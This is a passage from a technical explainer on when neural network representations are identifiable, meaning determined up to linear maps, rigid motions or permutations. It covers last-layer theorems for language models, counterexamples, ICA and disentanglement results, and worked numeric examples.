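5. If K′ also has an inverse, then so does A.

The matrix K has an inverse if the chosen differences are linearly independent and so span all d dimensions. This is the *diversity condition*, and Roeder and colleagues require it of both models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that requires it of only one model, but that model's representations must also span the space. Since f(x) = Af′(x), a non-invertible A would confine f(x) to a smaller subspace. The representations span the whole space, so A must be invertible. Substituting Af′(x) for f(x) in step 2 then shows that the unembedding differences also match, up to the matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀ.

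Khemakhem and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2020 for energy-based models, which can have continuous outputs. Roeder and colleagues report that Khemakhem's group also gave stronger conditions under which only the scale of each coordinate remains free.

The proof assumes that the two models make the same predictions. To conclude that separate training runs reach the same representation, we must also show that they reach the same predictions. Nelson and colleagues show that runs that reach the lowest loss do so if, for each input, one of the distributions the model can produce is better than all the others. This holds even if the model cannot reproduce the true distribution.

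### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a model has three tokens, A, B and C, with unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With A as the reference, subtracting its unembedding from those of B and C gives the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the representation must consist of the log ratios log[p(B)/p(A)] and log[p(C)/p(A)]. A second model has unembeddings (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2) for the same tokens, so its differences are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The table gives the representations that produce the stated probabilities in each model.

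| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| First model's representation | (0.69, 1.10) | (−0.69, −0.69) |
| Second model's representation | (0.35, 0.75) | (−0.35, −0.35) |

The matrix A with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) turns the second model's representation into the first's in both contexts, apart from rounding. It would do so in any other context, because once the unembeddings are fixed, the probabilities determine the representation.

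The diversity condition fails if the unembeddings are instead (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), an example from *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025). Subtracting the first unembedding from the other two gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line. The representation (5, 1) then gives the scores 5, 6 and 4, and (−3, 1) gives −3, −2 and −4. Both sets of scores give the probabilities 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, because the first coordinate of the representation adds the same amount to every score.

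The first coordinate can therefore be any function of the input. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to it, which bends a straight line of representations into a curve. It could also be 1 for French text and −1 for everything else. The representations would then form two separate clusters, but this would have no effect on the predictions.

A model needs at least d + 1 outputs to satisfy the condition. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 it needs. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised unembeddings satisfy the condition with probability one. A classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer can't satisfy it, because nine differences span at most nine dimensions.

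### Models of different widths

The proof also requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, so it doesn't apply to two different sizes of GPT-2. Marconato and colleagues drop this requirement and the diversity condition by working out which parts of the representation affect the output.

Let F be the subspace that the representations f(x) span, and G the subspace that the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span. Project G at right angles onto F and call the result M. Project F onto G and call the result N. If P_M and P_N are the orthogonal projections onto these subspaces, then

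f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = P_M f(x) · P_N(g(y) − g(y₀)),

so only the part of f(x) in M and the part of the difference in N matter. M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's *effective complexity*.

Suppose that in three dimensions F is the plane spanned by the first two axes and G is the plane spanned by the first and third. Then M and N are both the first axis. The representation (2, 7, 0) and the difference (3, 0, 5) have a dot product of 6, and changing the 7 does not affect it. M and N can also differ. If F is the horizontal axis of a plane and G is the diagonal, then M is F and N is G, even though F and G meet only at the origin.

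Two models of any widths are *extended-linearly equivalent* if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices B and C with

P_M f(x) = B P_M′ f′(x),

P_N(g(y) − g(y₀)) = C P_N′(g′(y) − g′(y₀)),

where B maps M′ invertibly onto M, C maps N′ invertibly onto N, and BᵀC = P_M′P_N′. This last equation makes the dot products agree. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same vocabulary make the same predictions if and only if they are equivalent in this sense.

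In the failed example above, the unembedding differences all lie along the second axis, so if the representations span the plane, the model's effective complexity is 1. A one-dimensional model with unembeddings 0, 1 and −1, and with the original model's second coordinate as its representation, makes the same predictions. That coordinate is the same in both models up to scale, but the original model's first coordinate has no counterpart in the one-dimensional model.

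### Linear properties that hold in all such models or none

Researchers often find simple linear patterns in language models. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" tends to be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues asked which of these patterns one could infer from a model's predictions alone.

Their main result concerns questions appended to a text. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and q a question such as "Is the text written in English?". Write sq for the text followed by the question. Let Γ be a subspace containing the unembedding differences between the possible replies, here g("yes") − g("no"). The model *linearly represents* q on Γ if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that, for every text s,

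P_Γ f(sq) = P_Γ(A_q f(s) + a_q).

In other words, as far as the reply is concerned, adding the question applies the same linear map and shift to the representation of every text. A linear classifier on f(s), known as a linear probe, can then reproduce the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" exactly, before anyone asks the question.

If one model has this property, every model with the same predictions also has it on the corresponding subspace, provided that Γ lies in N and the image of A_qᵀP_Γ lies in M. This image consists of the directions of f(s) that the map depends on. Both conditions hold under the diversity condition, since M and N are then the whole space.

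The failed three-token example, where Γ is the second axis, shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose that appending a question always makes the second coordinate equal to three times the text's first coordinate. The model then linearly represents the question, but this representation depends on the first coordinate, which an equivalent model could distort arbitrarily, for instance with the cosine wave. That model would give the same replies without the linear pattern.

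Parallel differences are less secure. Marconato and colleagues prove that g(y₁) − g(y₀) and g(y₃) − g(y₂) are parallel within N exactly when

log[p(y₀|s)/p(y₁|s)] = β log[p(y₂|s)/p(y₃|s)]

for some non-zero constant β and every text s. Parallelism within N is therefore a regularity in the predictions, and all equivalent models share it. It is a demanding regularity, because the odds of "easy" against "easiest" would have to move in step with those of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every possible context. Outside N, the differences can point anywhere.

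Published plots nevertheless show parallel differences in the full space. These plots usually come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. If real models had large components that didn't affect predictions, those components would dominate the plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that these components are small in practice. Either the diversity condition holds in these models, or training or architecture favours solutions without such components. Training could do this, for example, by finding small-weight solutions like those Braun and colleagues studied in linear networks.

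### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem is useful in practice only if models with nearly equal predictions have nearly equivalent representations. In encouraging early experiments, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear maps that make two sets of representations as correlated as possible. An average correlation of 1 means one set is a linear transformation of the other.

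The first experiment trained two small networks to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, using two-dimensional representations. The correlation between the two networks' representations reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. A second experiment trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs to match the top part of an image with the bottom part. Agreement between runs rose with more training, more data and more neurons per layer (from 64 to 8,192). A third compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the models' last layers agreed much more closely than three earlier layers did.

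Nielsen and colleagues showed that this pattern is not guaranteed in general, at least when the difference between two models' predictions is measured in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from p to p′ is the average of log[p(y|x)/p′(y|x)] over inputs, and over outputs drawn from p. They proved that for any positive ε, there are two models whose KL divergence is below ε but whose representations are not linear transformations of each other.

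Their construction gives all unembeddings the same length ρ and places each representation closer in angle to the unembedding of its correct label than to any other. The second model permutes the unembeddings among the labels and moves the representations with them. A version with four labels in a plane is easy to check by hand.

| Label | Direction in first model | Direction in second model |
|---|---|---|
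| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each input's representation is the direction shown for its label, and each label's unembedding is ρ times that direction. No linear map can turn the first model's representations into the second's. Such a map would have to send (1, 0) to itself and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), but a linear map that keeps (1, 0) in place must also keep (−1, 0) in place.

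On an input with label A, the first model gives A, B, C and D the scores ρ, 0, −ρ and 0. The second gives them ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. If the four labels are equally common, the KL divergence works out as

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)),

which is 0.13 for ρ = 3, 0.015 for ρ = 6 and 0.00007 for ρ = 12. Both models become almost certain of the correct label, while their representations stay where they were. They still disagree about which wrong label is more likely, and this disagreement grows with ρ when measured in log probabilities. The KL divergence hardly registers it because it weights each output by its probability. The identifiability proof, by contrast, relies on the log ratios of unlikely outputs just as much as on those of likely ones.

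In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

The same problem affects training. If each input in a dataset has only one correct label, a model can always lower its loss further by lengthening its unembeddings, so two runs have no single best distribution to share. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss on such data with representations that are not linearly related. Language is less extreme, but they point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

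One experiment tested for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. Equally good models can therefore have dissimilar representations, but these two did not make nearly equal predictions, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Using only two dimensions also forces the ten class clusters into some arrangement around the origin, which a wider representation might avoid.

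### A distance that gives a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a distance between predictions that does limit how far representations can differ. Let s(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), and let s′(y) be the same quantity for p′. The main term is the standard deviation across inputs of

log p(y|x)/s(y) − log p′(y|x)/s′(y),

taken for the output y where it is largest. The full distance also includes the corresponding term for y₀, terms that exchange the roles of inputs and outputs, and a lightly weighted comparison of the spreads themselves. Unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. In the four-label example with A as the reference, the main term for label B is 0.63 whatever the value of ρ, because the log probabilities vary in proportion to ρ and so do the spreads that divide them.

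If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the vectors Kᵀf(x) and K′ᵀf′(x) from step 3 of the proof is at most 2dε. These vectors would be equal if the two models' predictions were equal. The dissimilarity is 0 when one set of vectors is a rotated copy of the other, apart from shifts and the scales of the coordinates, and 1 when the two sets are uncorrelated. The theorem requires both models to satisfy versions of the diversity condition, and it excludes models in which two outputs always have the same probability.

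Because the dissimilarity can't usefully exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, so the guarantee did not apply to them. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in their experiments the two measures were related even where the bound was uninformative. When they trained networks with 16 to 256 neurons per layer on synthetic data, the wider networks had closer predictions by this distance and more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues also found more similar representations in wider networks. So far, the evidence that ordinary training leads to linearly related representations comes mainly from measurement.

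### Earlier layers

All these results concern the last representation, which the model maps linearly to its scores. Interpretability researchers often study earlier layers, whose outputs later layers transform nonlinearly. Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem for the earlier layers. It requires a limit on how much the later layers distort distances, instead of the diversity condition.

Split the network at the layer of interest, so that f maps inputs to that layer's representations and h maps these to the output. Suppose that for any two nearby representations z and z′,

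‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖.

If L = 0, the later layers preserve local distances exactly, and if L = 0.1, they stretch or shrink them by at most about 10%. Suppose two training runs produce the same overall function, so that h(f(x)) = h′(f′(x)) for every input x.

1. Since h′ has an inverse on its outputs, f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T applies h and then undoes h′.
2. Each of the two steps in T changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L².
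3. If Δ is the largest distance between two representations, T therefore changes any distance by at most (2L + L²)Δ.
4. A theorem in geometry by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001) shows that such a map lies close to one that preserves distances exactly. On a suitable region, an exact map of this kind is a rigid motion, meaning a combination of rotation, reflection and shift.

The conclusion is that some rigid motion U satisfies

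‖f′(x) − U(f(x))‖ ≤ c√(2L + L²) Δ

for essentially every input, where c depends only on the number of dimensions. Nelson and colleagues call this near-identifiability up to rigid motions. It is a stronger kind of agreement than the last-layer theorem provides, but it is only approximate.

The bound is very loose. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so if the later layers distort distances by 1%, the permitted error is 2.7 times Δ and the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee an error below a tenth of Δ, L would have to be at most about 0.000014.

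The theorem also assumes that the later layers are smooth and never send two representations to the same output, which excludes a classifier that merges all pictures of dogs. The representations must fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Separate clusters with empty space between them don't form such a region. The theorem therefore excludes the clearest cases of one kind of discrete concept.

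Nelson and colleagues extend the result to language models by using the last-layer theorem to supply the matching outputs. But that theorem determines the last representation only up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch distances. Agreement up to a rigid motion also requires limiting this stretching, for example by measuring distortion all the way to the log probability ratios.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the size of L is hard to check in a trained network. The limit has to hold everywhere in the representation space and for every solution training could reach, and sampling can miss the worst point. As indirect support, they point out that weight decay, residual connections and some kinds of normalisation tend to keep a network from stretching small changes very differently in different directions. But even if every stretching factor is within 10% of 1, their formula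 gives L = 0.22, which is far too large for the bound to be informative.

Nelson and colleagues tested the predicted trend on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. These networks compressed each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers. The researchers reduced the distortion in the later layers by changing the activation function in steps from ReLU to fully linear. As the distortion fell, pairs of independently trained networks agreed more closely up to a rigid motion, even when they reconstructed the digits less well. The main estimate of L was an average over sampled points, although the theorem requires the maximum. Using the largest sampled value gave a similar trend.

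### Agreement between retrained models

Nelson and colleagues also compared larger models that others had trained, using pairs of language models (Pythia-160M), image classifiers (ResNet-18) and masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. For each pair, they found the transformation of each type that best mapped one model's representations to the other's. The table gives the average remaining error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

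| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid motion and overall scale | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

In every pair, matching neurons one to one worked worst, so single neurons did not keep their roles between runs. Independent component analysis, a method for choosing axes, recovered part of the match without comparing the models directly. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear agreement between the language models as excellent, but the error of 0.131 is hard to interpret. It is a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations, which may be much greater than a typical distance and would then make the error look small. They also fitted and tested each map on the same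 data. A linear map between 768-dimensional representations has about 590,000 parameters, so some of its advantage over a rigid motion may come from overfitting.

The Pythia and ResNet-18 measurements come from the last hidden layer, so they test the last-layer theorem. Only the masked autoencoders test the theorem about earlier layers, and in them, fitting a general linear map left less than half as much error as fitting a rigid motion. Unless overfitting explains the gap, representations from different training runs differ by substantial stretching as well as rotation. The closest evidence here on the middle layers of language models, where much interpretability work takes place, is the GPT-2 comparison by Roeder and colleagues, in which earlier layers agreed less than the last one.

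## When a representation matches the factors behind the data

Training runs can all learn the same wrong representation because they share an architecture, a loss and a dataset. For example, suppose two factors, a and b, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and we observe both directly. The direction of greatest variance is then a + b and the direction of least variance is a − b, so principal component analysis returns these two combinations on every run, up to sign and scale, instead of a and b.

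Showing that representations match the true factors, and not only each other, requires an assumption about the factors or about how they generate the data. Much of the literature on this problem, known as disentanglement, starts by assuming that the factors are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

### Why independence is not enough

Let s be a vector of n independent Gaussian factors with mean zero and variance one, and suppose we observe the linear mixture x = As. The density of s is

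p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2).

It depends only on the length of s, which a rotation R preserves, so the rotated factors Rs have the same distribution as s. Since As = (AR⁻¹)(Rs), a model with factors Rs and mixing matrix AR⁻¹ also produces exactly the same data. The 53-degree rotation used earlier gives

s₁′ = 0.6s₁ − 0.8s₂ and s₂′ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂.

The new factors each have variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence. Collecting more data does not help to find A. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, the means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and there are too few covariances to solve for all n² entries of A.

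Nonlinear mixing makes the problem worse. Children's age and height are related, but a growth chart can convert height into a percentile for the child's age. This percentile is independent of age, since a tenth of children at every age fall in the bottom tenth for that age. The two independent factors behind the data could therefore be age and this percentile, or they could be height and the percentile of a child's age among children of the same height.

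Darmois showed in 1952 that this construction, g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁), works in general, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended it slightly in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because independence alone would let any observed variable count as a factor. Assuming particular distributions for the factors does not help, since a further transformation can give each recovered factor any distribution.

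Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors s with a density, infinitely many invertible functions f leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every factor. One such function converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentiles to Gaussian values, rotates those values, and then reverses the first two steps. If there are two factors, both uniform between 0 and 1, the 53-degree rotation leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged but takes (0.5, 0.9) to (0.15, 0.78), so changing only the second factor changes both outputs. A model that uses f(s) as its factors, and undoes f before generating the data, fits exactly as well as the true model.

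The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, so it doesn't rule out methods whose assumptions match some structure in the data. Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods on seven image datasets, training more than 12,000 models. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

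### Independent factors that are not Gaussian

The rotation argument works only if the density is the same in every direction, and independent factors have such a density only if they are Gaussian. If the mixing is linear, most of the ambiguity therefore disappears when the factors are non-Gaussian. Suppose, for example, that each of two factors is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The same rotation then has the following effect.

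| Original factors | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated factors | (−0.2, 1.4) | (1.4, 0.2) | (−1.4, −0.2) | (0.2, −1.4) |

The rotated factors are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. If the first is −0.2, for example, the second must be 1.4.

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this. It first whitens the data, transforming them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. It then only has to find an orthogonal map. ICA chooses the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves. One way to measure this is to compare the average fourth power with 3, its value for a standard Gaussian variable. In the example, the average is 1 for the original factors and 1.92 for the rotated ones.

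Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of this for factors with smooth densities. Suppose an orthogonal matrix A gives another set of independent coordinates, y = As.

1. Let ℓᵢ be the log density of factor i. Since s = Aᵀy, the log density of y is the sum of the terms ℓᵢ(sᵢ). Its matrix of second derivatives with respect to y is ADAᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries ℓᵢ″(sᵢ).
2. The coordinates of y are independent, so their log density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. This makes ADAᵀ diagonal too.
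3. If the factors are Gaussian, every ℓᵢ″ equals −1, so ADAᵀ is diagonal for any orthogonal A.
4. If they are not Gaussian, ℓᵢ″ varies, and we can choose a point where the entries of D all differ. ADAᵀ is then diagonal only if A is a signed permutation.

The original scale of each factor is also unknown, so ICA recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale. The proof still holds if one factor is Gaussian. It does not cover data with more factors than dimensions, the case sparse dictionaries are meant to handle.

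### Extra information about the factors

For nonlinear mixing, one option is to observe an auxiliary variable that changes the factors' distributions, such as a time segment, a class label or the country in an international study. The factors must be independent once we know this variable. Suppose that in segment τ the log density of factor i is

bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ(τ, i) qᵢ(sᵢ),

where only the number λ depends on the segment. The log density of the data also contains a term for how the mixing stretches space. This term and the bᵢ are the same in every segment, so subtracting the log density for segment 0 removes them, just as dividing by a reference token's probability removed the denominator in the last-layer proof. What remains is a weighted sum of the qᵢ(sᵢ). With more segments than factors, and enough variation between them, one can solve for the qᵢ(sᵢ) up to a linear map, which ICA then resolves.

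The result is each qᵢ(sᵢ), in an unknown order, rather than sᵢ itself. If the factors are Gaussian with mean zero and only their variances change, qᵢ(sᵢ) is sᵢ², so 3 and −3 give the same value. Hyvärinen and colleagues report a stronger result for time series in which each factor depends on its own past. Under further conditions, including sufficient non-Gaussianity, one can recover each factor up to an increasing or decreasing function, still in an unknown order.

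Training on several prediction tasks can also help identify the factors. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with one shared representation and a separate linear output for each task. Suppose that every target is a linear function of d factors plus noise, and that d of the tasks have linearly independent weights. A network that predicts optimally then recovers the factors up to an invertible linear map, by much the same argument as for unembeddings. To reduce this ambiguity, Chen and colleagues assume that in each task some factors cause the target and others are effects of it, and that this division varies between tasks. Only the order and scale of the factors then remain ambiguous. The variation between tasks makes this possible even though all the distributions in the model are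 Gaussian, whereas ICA relies on non-Gaussianity.

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same input, such as two crops of a photograph, and dissimilar ones to different inputs. Nelson and colleagues cite a theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) that such training can recover the factors up to a rigid motion. The theorem assumes that the alterations shift the true factors equally in all directions. Cropping would violate this if it changed an object's position but not its colour. Because the assumption is symmetric under rotation, it is unsurprising that a rotation remains undetermined.

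Comparisons between classes can also separate factors. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) use a table of which classes have which concepts. For every concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has it and the others together have all the remaining concepts. For example, with the concepts "predator", "shell" and "ocean", comparing sharks with sea turtles isolates "predator" and "shell", since both animals live in the ocean. Comparing sharks with tigers and tortoises isolates "ocean", since only sharks live there and the other two animals together have the remaining concepts. If all dog breeds bark and are furry, no comparison between breeds can separate those two traits.

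Zheng and colleagues prove that, under this condition and some technical ones, one can recover each concept up to order and an invertible function. The model must also use no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does. Oddly, the proof differentiates the concepts with respect to the class variables, as if class membership were continuous.

The table compares what each approach assumes and achieves.

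| Approach | Main assumptions | What stays ambiguous | Can one check the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | linear mixing; independent factors, at most one Gaussian | order, sign, scale | partly: dependent outputs count against them, but independent outputs do not rule out nonlinear mixing |
| Auxiliary variable | factors independent given the variable, which changes their distributions | order, a function of each factor | partly: the change is visible in the data, but the independence of the true factors is not |
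| Several tasks | targets linear in the factors; enough different tasks | invertible linear map | partly: one can inspect the learned weights and the fit |
| Several tasks with causal roles | also, causes and effects vary between tasks | order, scale | not directly: the roles belong to unobserved factors |
| Contrastive learning | alterations shift the factors equally in all directions | rigid motion | not without the true factors |
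| Class contrasts | sufficiently different sets of concepts | order, an invertible function of each concept | only indirectly, through the estimated table |

### Applying ICA to trained networks

ICA can run on any set of vectors, including a trained network's representations. Nelson and colleagues prove that if training runs agree up to an invertible linear map with error ε, then whitening and ICA make them agree up to a signed permutation. The new error is at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the representations and the version of ICA. For the Pythia models, ICA closed 25% of the gap in error between matching neurons one to one and fitting the best rigid motion. The figure was 40% for ResNet-18, and 59% and 38% for the two pairs of masked autoencoders. This is only statistical identifiability, because ICA searches for the least Gaussian axes whether or not any independent factors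 exist.

The structural identifiability result assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process generating the data from them nearly preserves local distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. The inverse of the true process can then be treated as another encoder, whose representation is the factors themselves. The theorem about earlier layers applies to this ideal encoder and the trained one, so their representations agree up to an approximate rigid motion. ICA reduces the rigid motion to a signed permutation.

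Nelson and colleagues motivate the assumption about distances with images of a white square on a black background. A small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts, but it changes more pixels if the square is larger. If the sides of the squares vary by a factor of four, the stretching varies by a factor of two. As with earlier layers, the bound is informative only if the distortion is far smaller than this. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try ICA, but no useful guarantee even for simple images.

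The table gives modularity scores on four image datasets with known factors. Modularity measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor (1 is perfect). The last column is for QLAE, an autoencoder that restricts each coordinate to a small set of learned values.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | Best specialised continuous model | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
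| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

ICA made a large difference on the three computer-generated datasets but little difference on MPI3D, which contains real images of a robotics setup. The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings for all the methods, so these are best-case scores. QLAE did at least as well as ICA on every dataset. The factors in such benchmarks often take only a few values (Shapes3D has four shapes and ten object colours), so QLAE's discrete representation may do well because it matches the data.

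Another experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. The images vary with biology and with technical conditions, such as the plate that held the cells. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish images of cells with a disrupted gene from 22,062 control images, and tested them on images from plates not used in training. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random disrupted example above a random control.

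| Gene | Original representation | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The random rotation is a good control because it changes the axes but keeps all the information. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from well-chosen axes. ICA also concentrated the relevant information. After ICA, the most useful quarter of the coordinates predicted the disruption 39% better than the rest did, compared with 16% better in the original representation.

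The gains over whitening are small but consistent. It is unclear how far the classifiers had to generalise, because the main text describes training on 80% of the plates but the appendix describes training on one plate at a time. Nobody knows the true biological factors, and a masked autoencoder cannot reconstruct hidden parts of an image perfectly, so the structural theorem does not strictly apply. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that ICA finds useful axes.

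### Continuous coordinates or discrete concepts

When only signed permutations remain, theory singles out a few isolated axes, and directions between them mix several factors. Concepts might be discrete in this one sense, but the values along each axis can still be continuous. Zheng and colleagues found concepts such as sleeve length and heel height in images of clothing, and their theory assumes smooth, positive densities with no gaps between clusters. The only discrete structure they recover is the table linking concepts to classes, and the classes were labelled in advance.

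*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to discrete concepts by recovering categories of continuous factors. The proof relies on sudden jumps in the factors' joint density. A diffeomorphism, which is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, can stretch a density but can't create or remove a jump. If the density jumps where one factor equals 0.5 and where it equals 2, whatever the values of the other factors, the jumps divide that factor's range into three bins. An unknown diffeomorphism may bend the boundaries between bins, but any diffeomorphism that straightens them into a grid along the axes recovers the bin of every data point, up to the order of the factors and the direction of each. The position within a bin is lost.

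The factors may be correlated, but each needs at least one jump in density, and together the jumps must form a grid. With finite data, a jump is hard to distinguish from a steep slope, which a diffeomorphism could flatten. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a training penalty that favours steep changes in density along the axes. The method outperformed those it was compared with on all the paper's disentanglement benchmarks. But because the penalty encourages steep changes, finding them in the learned representation doesn't show that the original factors had any.

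Barin-Pacela and colleagues say their theorem is not meant for truly discrete factors, but other theorems assume discrete variables from the start. Chen and colleagues describe work by Willetts and Paige (2021) and Kivva and colleagues (2022) in which the factors come from a mixture of distributions. The choice of distribution acts like an auxiliary variable that doesn't need to be observed. Kong and colleagues (2024) build on this to recover a hierarchy of discrete concepts, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that realistic methods based on the theory have yet to appear. These theorems give conditions under which a model can recover categories that already exist in the process behind the data, but they don't explain why a network would form categories where that process has none.

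## Which claims about a network survive the redundancy

Even if theory determines a representation only up to some group of transformations, many claims about it may hold whichever of those transformations we apply. For example, if a linear classifier can read the language of a text from a layer, a linear classifier can still do so after we shear the representation, though the shear may change whether two texts have perpendicular representations.

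### The invariance argument

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) turn this difference into a test in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Their argument has three premises.

1. Interpretability researchers want to describe what a model computes, not one way of writing down its weights.
2. Many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.
3. If a claim is true for one of these settings and false for another, the function cannot be what makes it true.

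It follows that a claim about the model must have the same truth value in every equivalent description.

The exact redundancies establish premise 2, and premise 3 is close to a point of logic. Premise 1 is easier to dispute, because researchers often care about the steps of a computation as well as its result. The two equivalent linear networks compared earlier really do differ, because only one represents an irrelevant direction. Yao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by considering only invertible weight changes that preserve the function for every setting of the weights, such as reordering neurons.

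To apply the test, let φ be the map from inputs to representations, F a procedure that extracts something from it, such as a direction, and P a statement about the result. For every g in the group, we need

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

The first equation requires F to be equivariant, and the second requires P to keep its truth value when g transforms m. Together they make P(F(φ)) the same for every equivalent representation.

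The relevant symmetry group depends on the part of the network. The redundancies described earlier for the residual stream are rotations and reflections, which preserve angles, but those of queries and keys can change angles, even with rotary embeddings. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, which depends on the angles between them. So two models with identical outputs could discard the keys for different words under KeyDiff.

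### An angle that predictions leave open

Suppose two contexts have the last-layer representations (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0. Now multiply every representation by the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1/2) and every unembedding by its inverse, diag(1/2, 2). The representations become (2, 1/2) and (2, −1/2), with cosine

(4 − 1/4) / (4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.88.

A token with unembedding (3, 1) had scores of 4 and 2 in the two contexts. Its new unembedding, (1.5, 2), gives the same scores. Every other token's scores also stay the same, so no prediction changes. With diag(1/2, 2), the cosine would be −0.88 instead, and other diagonal matrices can produce any value strictly between −1 and 1.

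In many transformers, one can multiply each gain of the final normalisation by any non-zero number and divide the matching column of the unembedding matrix by the same number without changing the model's output. The exception is a model that also uses that matrix to embed its input.

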